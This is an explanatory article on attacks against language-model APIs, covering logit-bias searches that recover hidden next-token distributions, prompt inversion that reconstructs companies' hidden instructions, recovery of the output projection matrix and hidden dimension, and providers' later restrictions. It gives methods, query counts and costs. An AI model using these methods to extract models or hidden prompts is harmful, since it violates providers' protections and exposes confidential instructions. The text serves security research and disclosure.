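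Morris and colleagues run this search separately for every token in the vocabulary. They first double the bias until token $i$ becomes the most likely token, which sets the upper end of the range. They simulated such an API with Llama-2 and compared the search with sampling many replies and counting the tokens. The search produced useful logits in fewer queries, because random sampling almost never produces very unlikely tokens.

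Searching for one token at a time is inefficient because a reply that can only be $i$ or $R$ carries at most one bit of information. If the user biases 300 tokens at once, which was OpenAI's limit per query when Carlini and colleagues wrote, the reply can be any of 301 tokens and carries up to 8.2 bits.

Suppose the user of the toy model adds 0.5 to "sofa", 1.5 to "floor", 2 to "roof" and 6 to "moon". The biased logits are then 3 for mat, 2.5 for sofa, 2.5 for floor, 2 for roof and 4 for moon. The API returns only "moon", but the user learns that moon's biased logit is at least as high as each of the other four, so one reply gives four inequalities. For instance, moon's original logit is at most 6 below mat's.

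Carlini and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper limit on each relative logit. In each round, it sets the biases so that the tokens would tie if every logit were at the midpoint of its range. It then adds the new inequalities to those from earlier rounds and computes the tightest limits that satisfy all of them. This step is equivalent to finding shortest paths in a graph, so it takes little time for 300 tokens.

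With midpoint guesses, tokens with wide ranges win most rounds because they are more likely to be far above their guesses, so the other tokens rarely get a better lower limit. The improved version guesses higher within each range. With 300 tokens, each guess is about 98% of the way from the lower limit to the upper one. If every value in the range is equally likely, a given token is below its guess with probability of about 0.98, and all 300 are below theirs with a probability of about 1 in 301. $R$, whose relative logit is 0 by definition, wins in that case, so it wins about as often as it would if all 301 tokens had equal chances.

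### Precision and number of queries

Carlini and colleagues compared the recovered logits with the true ones and counted how many bits matched. The last column of the table shows their queries per logit multiplied by a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Method | API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens and a reference | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
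| Five tokens, no reference | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of −1 | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Search for one token at a time | Text only | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Parallel search, midpoint guesses | Text only | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Parallel search, higher guesses | Text only | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

The reference-token method needs the fewest queries and is the most precise, recovering 23 bits, close to the 24 that a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. The method that reads five tokens per query should have needed only 0.2 queries per logit, but it was unstable, and repeating queries with different biases tripled that number. When the API hides log-probabilities, the best attack needs about 15 times as many queries and loses five bits of precision.

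The parallel search leaves little room for improvement under the assumptions Carlini and colleagues used to calculate a limit. If the relative logits are independent and spread evenly over a range of 100, a user who can bias 300 tokens per query needs an average of at least 3.0 queries to recover each logit to 18 bits of precision. Real logits cluster, and a search that exploited this might need fewer queries.

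Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimated that recovering one distribution from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a top-5 API, would take 25,000 calls with log-probabilities and 800,000 without. The second figure, which is for searching one token at a time to a precision of one millionth, appears to be too low. The number of steps per token is the logarithm of 100/10⁻⁶, which they evidently took to base 10, giving 8. Each step halves the interval, so the base should be 2, which gives about 27 steps per token and 2.7 million calls in total.

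Distillation can work with less precision. An error of 0.01 in a logit changes the token's probability by about 1%, which hardly matters to a student model that is still learning. Fourteen steps per token are enough to get the error down to 0.01, about half as many as it takes to reach one millionth. Recovering the output projection matrix requires more precision because the attacker has to distinguish small real effects from rounding noise.

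These figures are for one position in one text. Finlayson and colleagues also show that someone who has worked out the model image can obtain each further distribution from about $h$ values instead of $V$.

### APIs that give varying answers

The methods so far combine thousands of replies as if they all described the same distribution. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API sometimes gave different log-probabilities for the same query. They suspected that each query could go to any of several copies of the model, running on different hardware with slightly different rounding. A user who combined replies from different copies would get a distribution that none of them had produced.

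Their solution is to leave the two most likely tokens unbiased and bias only $k-2$ others. The gap between the log-probabilities of the two unbiased tokens equals the gap between their logits, whatever the bias on the rest. If one copy always gives a gap of 1.0000 and another 1.0004, the user can tell which copy sent each reply. With $n$ copies, completing the distribution for at least one of them takes an average of $nV/(k-2)$ calls. For four copies and a top-5 API, that is 133,000 calls, more than five times as many as for an API that always gives the same answer.

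This works if there are only a few possible outputs and each has a recognisable gap. If every call had its own random error, no two replies could be grouped together, and the user would have to average over repeated queries.

### What the recovery assumes

The user must be able to bias any token by enough to close the gap between it and the visible tokens. If the largest permitted bias were 5, a token whose logit is 30 below the top one could not be recovered by any method that needs to bring it into the top k or make it the most likely token. The bias of −1 would still change the visible log-probabilities in principle, but the token's probability is around 10⁻¹³, so the change would be lost to rounding.

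All the methods that use log-probabilities also need the API to calculate them after adding the bias. If the toy model's API calculated them before adding it, a bias of +10 on "moon" would still make the model emit "moon", but the API would list mat at −0.445 and sofa at −1.445, as it did without the bias. OpenAI switched to this order after Carlini and colleagues reported their attack. The search for the switching point works even with this order, because the bias still affects which token the model emits.

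An API of this kind could still leak the full distribution if it reported the original log-probability of whichever token the model emitted. A user could then use logit bias to make the model emit each token in turn, recovering one log-probability per query. OpenAI's API prevents this by returning a placeholder of −9999 for emitted tokens outside the top 20.

The recovered logits are also the ones to which the provider adds the bias, which may differ from the last layer's raw output. For example, if the provider divides the logits by the temperature before adding the bias, the user recovers differences between the divided logits. The method recovers only these differences, not the logits' absolute values. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that rounding errors in the addition can also reveal the absolute values. These help in reconstructing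 the projection matrix, but a copier who only wants probabilities doesn't need them.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Besides distillation, the full distribution can be used for prompt inversion, which means reconstructing a prompt that the user cannot see, such as the instructions a company places before each customer's message. Morris and colleagues trained a second model to do this on pairs of prompts and next-token distributions from Llama-2 7B. Given only the distribution over the first token of the reply, the second model reproduced 27% of the test prompts exactly.

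Most of the information about the prompt was in the tail. In smaller runs, Morris and colleagues trained the inverter on the probabilities of only the most likely tokens and scored its output by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. The score was 38.5 with all 32,000 probabilities and 21.4 with the top 1,000, although those 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average. With the top 10 it was 4.6, no better than with the top token alone. A student may not need the tail to learn a skill, though, because the exact wording of a prompt can affect the probabilities of thousands of irrelevant tokens in ways that don't help to answer it.

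Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, extended the attack to many positions in the reply, since some parts of a prompt may influence only later tokens. Because all the logits depend on only $h$ numbers, their inverter needs $h+1$ log-probabilities at each position. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimate about 4,600 values per position instead of 100,277, so 21 positions require fewer values than one full distribution.

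Nazir and colleagues exactly recovered 60% of a test set of coding prompts for Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only the text of the replies. An inverter trained on 16 positions improved from 23% to 57% on the same prompts when it received 32 positions at test time. Researchers have continued to study inversion from text alone, for example in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) and *PTP* (2026), so withholding log-probabilities does not by itself keep a prompt secret.

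## Recovering the output projection matrix

Someone who collects full next-token distributions for many prompts can learn about the model itself, because the same output projection matrix $W$ produced them all. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to obtain complete logit vectors from two OpenAI models, then applied standard linear algebra to recover $W$ up to an ambiguity that no query can resolve.

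### The model image

In the equation $z = Wg$, the logit vector $z$ is the sum of the $h$ columns of $W$, each multiplied by one entry of the hidden vector $g$. Every logit vector has $V$ entries but is a mixture of the same $h$ columns, so all logit vectors lie in an $h$-dimensional subspace, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model image.

In a model with three tokens (red, green and blue) and a hidden dimension of 1, $W$ is a single column, such as (3, 1, −1), and the hidden vector is a single number, $g$. A prompt with $g$ = 2 produces the logits (6, 2, −2), and a prompt with $g$ = −1 produces (−3, −1, 1). All of this model's logit vectors lie on one line in three-dimensional space, the line through zero and (3, 1, −1), so one nonzero logit vector is enough to find it.

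With a larger $h$, the attacker collects $n$ logit vectors as the columns of a $V \times n$ matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, then $Q = WH$. The rank of $Q$, which is its maximum number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed $h$ because $W$ has only $h$ columns. Once the prompts have produced $h$ independent logit vectors, further prompts add only linear combinations of them, so the rank stays at $h$.

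A singular value decomposition reveals the rank. It writes the matrix as

$$Q = U\Sigma M^{\top}$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how far the data extend along each direction, and $M$ records how much each prompt uses it. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank. For the two logit vectors of the toy model,

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

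the singular values are 7.416 and 0, so $h$ is 1.

The decomposition also yields the matrix itself. In the toy model, the non-zero column of $U\Sigma$ is (6.708, 2.236, −2.236), which is $W$ multiplied by 2.236. In general,

$$U\Sigma = WG$$

for some invertible $h$-by-$h$ matrix $G$ that the attacker does not know.

Log-probabilities reveal only the differences between logits, so an attacker using them first subtracts each vector's average from its entries. The two toy vectors become (4, 0, −4) and (−2, 0, 2), which still lie on one line. The attacker then recovers the column (2, 0, −2) instead of (3, 1, −1), again up to a scale factor.

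### Tests on open models

Rounding error makes the singular values after the first $h$ small instead of zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. They tested Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 queries, the number of sizeable singular values equalled the number of queries. With more queries, the number levelled off and a sharp drop appeared after almost exactly 2,048 singular values.

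They repeated the test on six open models. The last column shows the typical error per weight in the recovered matrix.

| Model | True h | Recovered h | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

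A randomly initialised matrix has an error of 0.02, at least 30 times as large as any error in the table. The researchers measured the table's errors after using the true $W$ to find the best $G$, which an outside attacker could not do.

GPT-2 Small is the only model for which the recovered dimension was off by more than 1. At the default numerical precision, its hidden vectors spanned only 757 dimensions. At higher precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be slightly fewer than it has by design.

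Storing the weights less precisely does not hide the dimension $h$. Carlini and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and found the same value with the same number of queries each time.

### OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues then attacked five models on OpenAI's API, with the company's permission. They used the method that compares four hidden tokens with a reference token in each query.

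| Model | Recovered h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Recovering the full matrices of ada and babbage, two small models from the GPT-3 family, cost less than $20 in total, and the results matched the real matrices to within 0.0007 per weight. The paper's text describes full-matrix recovery as successful for all five models, but its results table marks it as not carried out for the other three, to protect their weights.

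Finding $h$ takes far fewer logits than recovering $W$ because the logits of any $h+1$ or more tokens normally have the same rank as the full vectors. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 2,048, the attacker needs only about a fiftieth of the logits.

The logits also show how the model normalises its hidden vector, which nearly all language models do just before the last layer. Of the two common methods, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, only LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one direction. Models with LayerNorm usually then add a constant vector, which restores the missing direction, but subtracting the average logit vector from each logit vector cancels that constant. The measured dimension then falls by one for LayerNorm and stays the same for RMSNorm. By this test, ada and babbage both use LayerNorm.

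Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and published their estimate. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 distributions from the model and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They took this range as an upper limit, because any faulty output would add a direction and make the dimension look larger. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, because hidden dimensions are traditionally powers of two. That value would fit if about 504 of the outputs were faulty.

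That guess is much weaker than the measurement, because OpenAI does not always use a power of two. Its babbage-002 model, for example, has a hidden dimension of 1,536. Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. They noted that the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its parameters for each token.

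### Why G remains unknown

In the toy model, $W$ = (3, 1, −1) and $g$ = 2 give the logits (6, 2, −2). A model with half the weights, (1.5, 0.5, −0.5), and twice the hidden value, 4, gives the same logits. If the second model's hidden value is twice the first's for every prompt, no query can distinguish the two models.

For a larger $h$, any invertible matrix $S$ can take the place of the doubling:

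$$(WS^{-1})(Sg) = Wg$$

A real network could produce $Sg$ instead of $g$. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer reads from a running total and adds its output to it. Carlini and colleagues show that multiplying every layer's output by $S$ and every layer's input weights by $S^{-1}$ changes the running total throughout the network but leaves the logits unchanged.

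The proof needs adjusting for models that normalise the hidden vector, because normalisation fixes the vector's length and would cancel a $G$ that doubled it. The argument still holds for rotations and reflections, which preserve length, though LayerNorm adds one further condition. Even with unlimited queries, an attacker can therefore at best recover $W$ up to a rotation or reflection. This leaves about $h^2/2$ unknown numbers, compared with $h^2$ if $G$ were completely unknown. For $h = 4{,}096$, that is about 8 million instead of 17 million.

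Rounded weights might let an attacker determine $W$ itself. Providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, so it can take only a few values. Infinitely many matrices $WG$ fit the logits, but perhaps only one has all its entries among those values. Carlini and colleagues suggest searching for that matrix, and note that problems of this type are NP-hard in general, though some instances may be easy.

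### The ellipse

In principle, an attacker can use normalisation to narrow $G$ down to a rotation or reflection. If all hidden vectors have the same length, they lie on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid within the model image, so every logit vector lies on the ellipsoid's surface. If the toy model normalised its hidden value to 1 or −1, its logits would always be (3, 1, −1) or (−3, −1, 1). An attacker who saw both would know $W$ except for its sign.

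The attacker finds the ellipsoid by solving for the $h(h+3)/2$ coefficients of its equation, which requires as many points. For an ellipse in a plane, where $h = 2$, that is five points. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on Pythia-14M but considered it too expensive for large models.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) calculates the cost of the attack. The attacker needs on the order of $h^2$ outputs, with about $h$ log-probabilities for each. There are too few single-token prompts to produce that many outputs, so the prompts must also get longer, which adds a factor of $\log h$. The total is on the order of $h^3 \log h$ queries, compared with about $h$ outputs for the model image. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model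 the size of Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, they would have cost over $16 million.

Computation is the larger obstacle. The time to fit the ellipsoid grows as $h^6$, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on 64 processor cores for dimensions up to 256, then extrapolated to four years for babbage-002 and about 16,000 years for Llama 3 70B. They cautioned that these numbers are only meant to give an intuition. A faster algorithm could reduce them considerably.

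They propose using this difficulty to authenticate a model's outputs. Anyone who knows the ellipsoid can easily check whether a set of log-probabilities lies on it, but an outsider has no known way to fake log-probabilities that do. In their tests on four open models, each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipsoid than to any other model's. The check even distinguished the last two training checkpoints of one model.

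The ellipsoid is of little use for distilling the model. It removes only one of the $h$ degrees of freedom that each distribution has within the model image, and the choice of $G$ does not affect any probability.

### Completing a distribution from about h values

Once an attacker knows the model image, they can recover each further distribution from far fewer log-probabilities. Suppose an attacker has found that the logits of the toy model are always multiples of (3, 1, −1), and learns that after a new prompt red's logit is 1 higher than green's. Green is always as far above blue as red is above green, so blue's logit is 1 lower than green's, and the softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The attacker has recovered the whole distribution from two of the three tokens, without knowing $W$ exactly.

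For a larger model, Finlayson and colleagues first collect $h$ independent full distributions. Any new distribution is a combination of these, so the log-probabilities of $h+1$ tokens determine the rest, as they would if $W$ were known.

For a model with 100,000 tokens, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a top-5 API, they estimate that using the model image takes about 800 calls per distribution instead of 20,000. The more stable reference-token method would take about 1,024 calls instead of 25,000. The gain is greatest when each logit takes many queries to obtain. If the API returns only text, for example, the model image would reduce the parallel search from 370,000 queries per distribution to about 15,000.

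The attacker must first compute the image. Collecting 4,096 full distributions for this by the stable method takes 102 million calls, which Finlayson and colleagues estimated would cost $512. This expense is worthwhile if the attacker needs more than $h$ further distributions. One person can also compute the image and share it with others.

Distillation would still require about a billion calls for a training text of a million tokens, at 1,024 calls per position. At the price per call implied by the $512 estimate, these would cost around $5,000. But that estimate assumes single-token prompts, and in a real text every call has to include all the preceding tokens, which the API charges for each time.

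The model image also identifies a model, because two models with the same vocabulary almost never share an image, and even further training changes it. Finlayson and colleagues tested an output from one Pythia-70M checkpoint against the images of that checkpoint and several others. The output fit only the image of the checkpoint that produced it, and the test did not require the prompt. A customer could use this to check whether a provider has changed a model without notice. If the logits change but the image does not, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. If the image also changes, the last layer is different.

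The image can also be used to find tokens that can never be the most likely. In the toy model, green's logit is $g$, while red's is $3g$ and blue's is $-g$. Red's logit is higher than green's when $g$ is positive, and blue's is higher when $g$ is negative. In larger models, this happens to any token whose row in $W$ lies inside the convex hull of the other rows.

### Recovering the absolute level of the logits

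The attacks described so far determine neither $G$ nor the absolute level of the logits. An attacker who recovers the column (2, 0, −2) for the toy model cannot tell whether the true column is this one, (3, 1, −1) or (12, 10, 8). Chen and Gong found that the rounding of biased logits can reveal which one is correct, even if the API returns only the chosen token.

Computers commonly store numbers in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so it is 0.0000019 just below 32 and 0.0000038 just above. If the attacker chooses biases that bring two tokens' values close to 32, rounding may preserve a small difference between them below 32 but erase it above.

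Chen and Gong give an example with two pairs of logits, (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875). The logits in each pair differ by 2, so both pairs give the same probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second's.

| | Logits 30 and 28 | Logits 29.875 and 27.875 |
|---|---|---|
| First token with bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token with bias, exact | 32.0000014 | 31.8750014 |
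| Second token with bias, rounded | 32 | 31.8750019 |
| Token emitted | first, if it wins ties | second |

Above 32, the extra 0.0000014 is less than half the gap between adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds away, but below 32 the gap is smaller and the same amount rounds up. The emitted token therefore shows whether the logits landed above or below 32, and a series of such tests can find the exact value of both logits. This takes at most 52 queries if the attacker already knows a range containing the logits and the system adds biases in 32-bit arithmetic, breaks ties consistently and computes the same logits every time.

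Chen and Gong recovered the exact logits of Qwen3-0.6B for all 128 test prompts on each of three widely used model-serving programs, using a wider search that tries two ranges and several pairs of tokens. This search needed about 119 queries on average.

They ran these programs on their own machines under fixed conditions. In a separate test on two small models, they varied the batch size, the number of prompts processed together. The chosen tokens stayed the same, but the logits moved by up to five rounding steps, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs differed between two batch sizes. A commercial service that groups customers' requests in changing batches may therefore have no single exact value to recover.

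An attacker who knows the absolute level of the logits can complete the output projection matrix. The toy model's average logit is 2 when $g$ is 2 and −1 when $g$ is −1, so it always equals $g$. Every weight must therefore be 1 higher than in the centred column (2, 0, −2), which gives (3, 1, −1). For a larger $h$, the attacker finds one such correction for each column.

Chen and Gong did this for TinyStories-260K, a very small model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64. They used only the emitted tokens and did not assume knowledge of the hidden dimension. The recovered 512-by-64 matrix matched the real one, up to $G$, with a relative error of at most four millionths. Without the correction, the typical error per weight was 0.189. Each prompt took about 14,300 queries, of which fewer than 270 were for the absolute level. Nearly all the rest were for the ordinary search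 for relative logits, which took about 27 steps per token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 would require many more queries.

Someone who only wants to distil the model can skip this step, because the softmax ignores the absolute level.

### Inferring the number format

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2026) showed that the log-probabilities from a single API call can reveal how a model stores its logits, even if the API doesn't support logit bias.

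A log-probability is a logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, which is the same for all 20 tokens. Suppose the model stores its logits in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The first token's logit must then be one of at most 65,536 values. Each candidate implies a value for the logarithm, which the user can test by adding it to the other 19 log-probabilities. If the sums are all BF16 values, the format is almost certainly BF16, because 20 numbers in a finer format would hardly ever fit the coarser one by chance. If no candidate passes, the user tries the next format.

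*precision extraction*, a blog post about the same research, gives an example with five log-probabilities, including −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806. Adding 3.137399 turns these three into 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308594, which BF16 can represent. If only one softmax total passes this test, the user also learns the absolute level of the logits without making any of Chen and Gong's queries.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Gemini 2.0 appeared to use 32-bit logits. The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the 32-bit ones, because the method defaults to 32-bit when no coarser format fits. It would therefore also return 32-bit for a provider that rescaled BF16 logits in 32-bit arithmetic before the softmax. The test covers only the logits, and other parts of the model may use other formats.

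The blog post calls this a relatively minor leak, but a copier can learn from it how finely the teacher distinguishes between tokens. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by several per cent.

### What the last layer is worth

Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192. Its output projection matrix therefore contains 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the model's 70 billion parameters. The share is larger in small models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the matrix has 156 million weights, about a quarter of the total.

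This method cannot recover the other layers because it depends on a linear step from a small number of dimensions to a much larger one. An attacker who has $WG$ can calculate the hidden vector for any prompt, up to $G$, but cannot repeat the attack on these vectors to recover the previous layer. The vectors come out of normalisation and other non-linear operations and already fill nearly all of their $h$ dimensions, so stacking them reveals no smaller subspace. Carlini and colleagues write that a single non-linearity is enough to break the attack.

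Other researchers have extracted whole networks with non-linear layers, but only small ones of a simple type. As Carlini and colleagues explain, those attacks work only if the attacker can vary the input continuously and observe very precise outputs. A language model accepts only whole tokens, and it contains components, such as attention, that the attacks cannot handle.

For a copier, the most useful result may be the model image, because it reduces the cost of obtaining full distributions. The matrix contains little information about how the model computes a hidden vector, which is where most of its ability lies. A copier could build $WG$ into a student with the same hidden dimension, but would still have to train all the other layers. The hidden dimension roughly indicates the model's size, which interests competitors, but Finlayson and colleagues doubt that knowing it would help anyone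 improve their own model.

Carlini and colleagues likewise saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer. They considered the attack important because it was the first to extract precise information about a deployed transformer's parameters, and because the recovered layer might help with other attacks. They left open whether such attacks threaten providers more than distillation through the same API does.

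## How providers have restricted log-probabilities and logit bias

Google and OpenAI changed their APIs before Carlini and colleagues published their attack on the last layer of a language model. The changes made it harder to recover the log-probabilities of tokens outside the top k, but the APIs still returned the top-k log-probabilities. People trying to copy a model lost more when the companies later removed log-probabilities from most reasoning models, which they did without giving a reason in their notices.

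### From echo to the changes of March 2024

OpenAI's API once let users combine log-probabilities with echo, a setting that repeats the prompt in the reply. The reply then listed log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens as well as the generated ones, so users could have the model score text written by someone else. Carlini and colleagues report that in 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting the two settings together, though it still allowed either one alone. Scoring a 1,000-token text had taken one call. Without the combination, it takes about 1,000 calls with increasingly long prompts, totaling roughly 500,000 prompt tokens.

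Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their attack in 2020, but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial language models. They built a proof of concept in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

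Both companies limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. A developer described the effect in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. They had been adding a bias of 100 to a few tokens so that only those tokens would appear in the top log-probabilities. After 3 March, the bias still influenced which token the model emitted, but it no longer changed the reported log-probabilities.

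At about the same time, OpenAI raised the number of log-probabilities per position from 5 to 20, according to a user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another thread on the forum. Copiers could now train on four times as many tokens per position, but to recover the rest of the distribution they had to search for it using only the emitted tokens. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack costs about ten times as much when the attacker cannot combine log-probabilities with logit bias. On that basis, their $8,000 estimate for extracting the output projection matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would rise to about $80,000.

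### Log-probabilities in late 2026

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning, usually hidden from the customer, before they answer. OpenAI has not offered log-probabilities for them since the first one, o1-preview, according to a forum member in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists log-probabilities and logit bias as parameters that reasoning models do not support.

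In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a new setting that turns reasoning off, which made some log-probabilities available again. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1 with reasoning off returned up to five alternatives per token, the most they requested. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the emitted token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

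These errors were probably faults rather than policy. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4* lists log-probabilities as supported on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when the reasoning effort is "none", the default for both. At any other effort, requests for them fail.

The strongest GPT-6 models do not support a reasoning effort of "none". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra supports neither that setting nor log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept that value, which implies that they can return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol, released only a week after GPT-6 Sol, does not accept it.

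Google went from offering log-probabilities to withdrawing them in about a year. In July 2025, Dong announced that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, would return between 1 and 20 log-probabilities per position. The previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also returned them, until users began getting an error message that the models did not support the feature. They reported this in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's forum, where one user said that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning log-probabilities as well.

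That last problem seems to have been temporary or limited to some models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt wrote that log-probabilities still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

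The table covers models from both companies. An effort of "none" means that the user has turned reasoning off.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 per position | −100 to 100, with no effect on the reported log-probabilities |
| o-series, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Not supported | Not supported on Azure |
| GPT-5.1 | Users got up to 5 with effort "none" | Not supported on Azure |
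| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with effort "none" | Not supported on Azure |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Implied with effort "none" | Not mentioned in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Not mentioned in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 to 20 per position | Not offered in 2025 |
| Gemini 3.x | No longer returned | No sign of it |

The entry on logit bias for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a thread in which a user asked for the feature and was promised that the request would be passed on to the product team.

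General documentation does not reliably show which parameters a particular model accepts. OpenAI still lists both parameters in its API reference but warns that support varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models. It refers to "supported" models on its logit bias help page without naming them. Azure's list makes no exception for models with reasoning turned off, although OpenAI makes one for log-probabilities.

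Model retirements also reduce access. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still available, but GPT-6 Astra returns only text. A copier who wants log-probabilities from OpenAI increasingly has to use an old model or a newer one with its reasoning turned off.

A hosting company's restrictions matter much less for models with public weights, because anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read every logit.

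### Documented reasons and guesses

Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, write that OpenAI and Google made the March 2024 changes to their APIs in response to the attack. The changes were meant to protect the models' last layer. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to prevent distillation, it probably would not have quadrupled the number of log-probabilities per position at the same time.

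Even so, users guessed at other causes. One member of OpenAI's forum attributed the change to a paper on extracting training data from ChatGPT. Another replied that the paper had come out in November 2023, more than three months earlier.

Carlini and colleagues give no specific motive for ending the use of echo with log-probabilities. They mention the restriction as an example of a common type of defence, in which a provider allows two features separately but not together.

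There is even less evidence about why providers restrict log-probabilities for reasoning models. OpenAI lists them as unsupported in its GPT-6 guide without saying why, and the answer to J_Kvt confirms only that Google's change was deliberate. A member of OpenAI's forum speculated that OpenAI had dropped the feature because it already needed a separate softmax to hide special tokens and any emitted token outside the top 20.

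Providers may also restrict log-probabilities on reasoning models because the values are less useful there. Suppose a model reasons for 2,000 hidden tokens, settles on "Paris" and then writes its answer. The log-probability of "Paris" in the answer will be close to zero because the model has already made its choice. It measures how predictable the answer was after the reasoning, which is not what a developer usually wants to know. It would also be hard to use for distillation, since the copier cannot see the hidden text that produced the distribution. This explanation is consistent with OpenAI allowing log-probabilities on some models once the user turns reasoning off, but it does not explain why Google withdrew a feature that had worked on its previews.

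OpenAI removes the temperature setting in the same cases. The company may not want users to interfere with how a reasoning model samples its tokens. The removal could also be a precaution, because Carlini and colleagues warn that an unrestricted temperature setting might leak logits over many queries. In the toy model, "moon" appears about once in 230 tries at a temperature of 1 but once in 28 at a temperature of 2, so a user who counts answers needs far fewer queries to estimate its probability.

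An intention to prevent copying is therefore plausible for the reasoning models but undocumented. The effect on a copier is the same either way.

### Defences and their costs

Most of the proposed defences protect the output projection matrix or the part of the distribution that the API hides. They do little to stop someone from training a student model directly on the top 20 log-probabilities it returns.

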